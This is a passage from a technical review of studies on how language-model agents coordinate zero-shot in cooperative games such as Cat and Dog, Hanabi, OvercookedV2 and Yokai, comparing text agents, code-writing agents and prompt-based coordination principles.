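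Other models had no usable code. When the researchers gave each model the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best, removing the wall as Alice and quitting as Bob when they saw only a signal.

The code agents' results show how far a model's idea of a natural code extends. The table shows averages over the five models. "Ten-round signalling" repeats a game like Cat and Dog with new labels. In the scrambled version, a hidden, random wiring connects Alice's buttons to the signals Bob sees.

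| Game | Own partner | Another program by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten-round signalling | 96 | 76 | 25 | 50 |
| Ten-round signalling, scrambled | 73 | 55 | 51 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other but −3.03 with other models' programs. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 10 and −1.63. An inter-seed test alone would have rated both models as excellent coordinators. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored poorly even with each other, averaging −7.5. Each same-model average is based on only three pairings.

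Many programs matched the options in order, so the cat went with "on". Others treated the lamp as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, and so paired "off" with the cat. Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order is a fragile basis for agreement, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The habit helps when every model shares it. Tiny Hanabi is a two-move card game, and the version in the table has two equally good codes. Nearly all the programs matched letters to numbers in order and so beat the safe option, which is the best that methods without access to the labels can do. In the original version, where one code is uniquely best, the average score between different models was only 6.48, because some programs chose the code with the highest payoff and others kept to alphabetical order. A similar conflict arose when the researchers offered one lever with a slightly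 higher reward and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher reward.

### New wording and longer reasoning

The text agents played Cat and Dog differently when the researchers renamed "light on" and "light off" as a red light and a blue light, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played well under the original names, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also quit more often as Alice, and even more often when the researchers translated the game into German.

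More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often ended with the model imagining a convention that it supposedly shared with its partner. Three newer models moved the other way, to very different degrees:

| Text agent playing Alice | Removes the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
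|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Newer models are not reliably better here, since the older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* also found that capability did not predict cooperation among eight language models, in a setting where the models were told to help and lost nothing by doing so.

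### Written principles in place of a shared code

Hayler and colleagues propose that, for language models, the learning rule designers agree on in advance could be a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that separate developers could all put in their prompts. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any signalling code that it could swap for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that it could reverse. Other-Play enforces much the same idea by relabelling the game. The proposal also resembles the suggestion by Treutlein and colleagues that designers share only high-level ideas.

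It worked very well in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.1 Fast's text agent, paired with itself, rose from −0.75 to 5, and the code agents' average score in pairings of different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 pairings scored 5 in every game. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games instead, two of the 16 pairings still averaged −1. Each pairing played only five games, but the difference in reliability is clear.

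The principles made agents do worse in games where players could have formed a convention as they went. In ten-round signalling, Grok 4.1 Fast's text agent, paired with itself, averaged 96 without the principles and 50 with them, because the principles led it to take the safe option every round. On the fragile bridge, each player waited for the other to go first, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. Hayler and colleagues prefer this excessive caution to relying on arbitrary codes, and note that off-belief learning would have the same weakness. The code agents gained little outside Cat and Dog and the lever game with the arrow. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, where these agents already agreed without the principles, adding the principles lowered their score between different models from 9.53 to 7.10.

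The researchers also automated the search for better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed new versions, and the search kept those that improved cross-play between Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in two games. The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written version and tells agents to prefer actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This is close to telling them, in plain language, to keep a broad prior over partners. As a text agent, Grok scored higher with this text than with the hand-written version, but the gains for other models were modest. Neither version helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi, where one common failure was that the player receiving a hint assumed a convention the player giving it did not follow.

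### Agents that test what they write

Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both this study and a follow-up that reached a much more favourable result. In the follow-up, Chirra and colleagues gave newer models the tools that programmers use:

1. The model receives the rules, a blank policy file and a simulator that it can run but whose code it cannot read. It has no internet access.
2. It writes a policy, runs it in self-play, studies the results and revises the code, for up to two hours.
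3. It keeps the version that it judges most likely to do well with independently written partners. It never sees a cross-play score.
4. The finished program plays without any further calls to the model.

Each model did this six times, starting from scratch each time with a differently worded prompt. The table compares the inter-seed cross-play of two of the strongest models with the best earlier result for each game. In OvercookedV2, one of the cooks cannot see the recipe. In Yokai, players try to group face-down cards by colour.

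| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, seen cards stay visible | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, from memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
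| Yokai, 16 cards, seen cards stay visible | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Most of these scores are close to what the same programs scored with their own partners. In Grounded Coordination Simple, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play. Among the four strongest models, the largest gap was in Test-Time Wide, where Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120. In Yokai from memory, both models in the table beat the human average of 5.7.

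Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. Mixed pairs beat the best earlier inter-seed score in every tested version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai, and the strongest pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models did worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averaged only 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time kitchens, where the cooks have to work out a code during the game.

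Because the policies are readable code, researchers can read their assumptions about a partner directly instead of training a probe. One of Claude Fable 5.1's cooks holds 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing, and reweights them after deliveries. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs, when it is the informed cook, instead estimates how its partner reads different arrangements of markers, then chooses the arrangement most likely to get the right dish. Each time it learns something, it also moves its belief 15% of the way back towards the prior, which lets it adapt to a partner who changes. Both programs have explicit priors over partners, which most agents trained by reinforcement learning lack.

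The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models only to maximise self-play scores, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. More capable models are thus also better at exploiting private conventions if their instructions reward them.

### Hanabi with conventions written down

Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game, which the usual definition of zero-shot coordination does not allow for. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave some of the coding agents the first level of the H-group conventions, a published set that many people use. The Will-Hanabi bot follows the same rules.

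| Agent | Own partner | Other seeds | AH2AC2 programs | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in each column | 24.53 | 24.43 | 19.70 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid built on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

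The coding agents trail the strongest earlier methods by about three points in self-play and inter-seed cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that beliefs that depend on a long history of play are hard to write as code, though recurrent networks can learn them over billions of steps. But the coding agents did far better with the Will-Hanabi bot than any earlier method in the comparison. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the conventions did not raise its score with the AH2AC2 programs, which imitate recorded human play.

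The hybrid combines the two approaches. A recurrent network trains in self-play with a strong entropy bonus, and an extra term penalises it for giving low probability to the action that the written program would choose:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × average of [ −log π(program's action | τⁱ) ]

The program steers the network towards human conventions, and self-play improves the choices those conventions don't determine. The resulting agent nearly matched the best earlier methods in self-play and inter-seed cross-play. It also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

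### Why did the two studies disagree?

Chirra and colleagues attribute their results to newer models and repeated refinement, and they tested both. They asked three models to write a policy in a single pass, as in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten games, all except Hanabi. Refinement improved on the single pass in 25 of 30 comparisons. In Demo Cook Simple, for example, it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 151 to 191. The first drafts that models wrote with the coding tools, before seeing any test results, beat the single-pass programs in only eight comparisons, so the benefit came more from the feedback than from the tools.

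GPT-5.6 Sol's results complicate this explanation. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it removed the wall at most 11% of the time. But in Grounded Coordination Simple, where pressing a button to reveal the recipe serves the same purpose as removing the wall, its single-pass programs averaged exactly 130 in both self-play and cross-play. Neither a newer model nor refinement can explain the difference.

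The games themselves may explain some of it. In OvercookedV2, the right dish earns a reward of 20, a wrong one loses 20 and pressing the button loses 5. Leaving aside the time each option takes, the expected reward is 40p − 20 for a private signal, where p is the probability that the partner reads it correctly, and 15 for the button. Signalling is better only if p is above 0.875, compared with 0.75 in Cat and Dog, so the safe choice is easier to see. A cook can also watch how its partner responds, whereas Alice moves only once.

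The prompts may explain more. Chirra and colleagues told their agents not to assume that partners shared their conventions, and to avoid private ones. These instructions closely resemble a coordination-friendly definition that Hayler and colleagues left out of their basic prompt and tested separately. Writing a program for both seats may also make the need for agreement more obvious than choosing one action does, although Hayler and colleagues had the opposite impression of the older models. Running the newer coding agents on Cat and Dog, with and without Chirra and colleagues' instructions, would be an easy way to test these explanations.

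### Reasoning about strangers, or a shared prior?

Independently written programs could work well together because each can handle a partner it knows little about, or because the models that wrote them learned from much the same text and make the same guesses. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared pretraining may help, and add that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. Testing mixed pairs of models cannot show which explanation is right, since the companies' training texts presumably overlap. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, every partner was a program written by a language model.

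The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe what makes them difficult, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model could draw a kitchen exactly. In two newly designed kitchens, four models scored between 45 and 77 in inter-seed cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a shared habit, such as matching options in order, still could, because it requires no knowledge of the benchmark.

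Pretraining gave the models useful knowledge for Hanabi. When questioned, they earned 83% to 89% of the marks for recalling the H-group conventions. This probably helps explain how Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot without being given the conventions. The programs for the Test-Time kitchens suggest that the models combine prior assumptions with adaptation. One program by GPT-6 Astra starts with the code that fits the layout of the counters, then switches to whatever code its partner has responded to correctly.

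Scrambling the labels would separate these factors, and results from Hayler and colleagues' older code agents give a first indication. In ordinary ten-round signalling, programs written by the same model outscored programs written by different models by about 51 points. With scrambled signals, the difference was under 4 points. We would expect this if programs by the same model had mainly shared a way of reading labels, though the standard errors range from 6 to 14 points. Running the same test on the newer coding agents would mean giving each run its own ingredient names, its own order of options and perhaps a mirrored kitchen.

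Agents could still share habits that do not depend on labels, such as whether to repeat or switch after a success. A stronger test would pair the agents with partners that have no pretraining, such as self-play networks with arbitrary codes, and compare the agents' scores with those of a best response to each partner. In the Test-Time kitchens, an agent that reasons about its partner should start badly and improve as it learns from successful and failed deliveries, while one that relies on a shared prior should keep misreading the signals.

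Researchers could also change only what the agent believes about its partner. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, recommend this kind of manipulation because different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour, but they warn that a model may not interpret a description as intended. Hayler and colleagues tried a version of this by telling text agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from 75%. Trusting a copy more is sensible if both use the same code, but GPT-5.2 now turned the light on for both animals. Its expectations responded to information about the partner, but it had no stable code to justify the extra trust.

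Reasoning about a partner also requires a prior that includes that partner. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents which sample a hypothesis about the other player and respond to it will eventually come close to an equilibrium in many infinitely repeated games. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's prior gives some probability to the other player's actual strategy. The experiments paired Qwen 3.5-27B with itself, so they did not test the agents with an unfamiliar kind of partner. Claude Fable 5.1 ran into this limit in its own tests for Test-Time Simple. It wrote several alternative partners to test its policy and made the policy change its signals when a cook seemed confused. But one of those partners signalled by the number of markers instead of their position, and the log for the version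 it kept still lists that code as incompatible.
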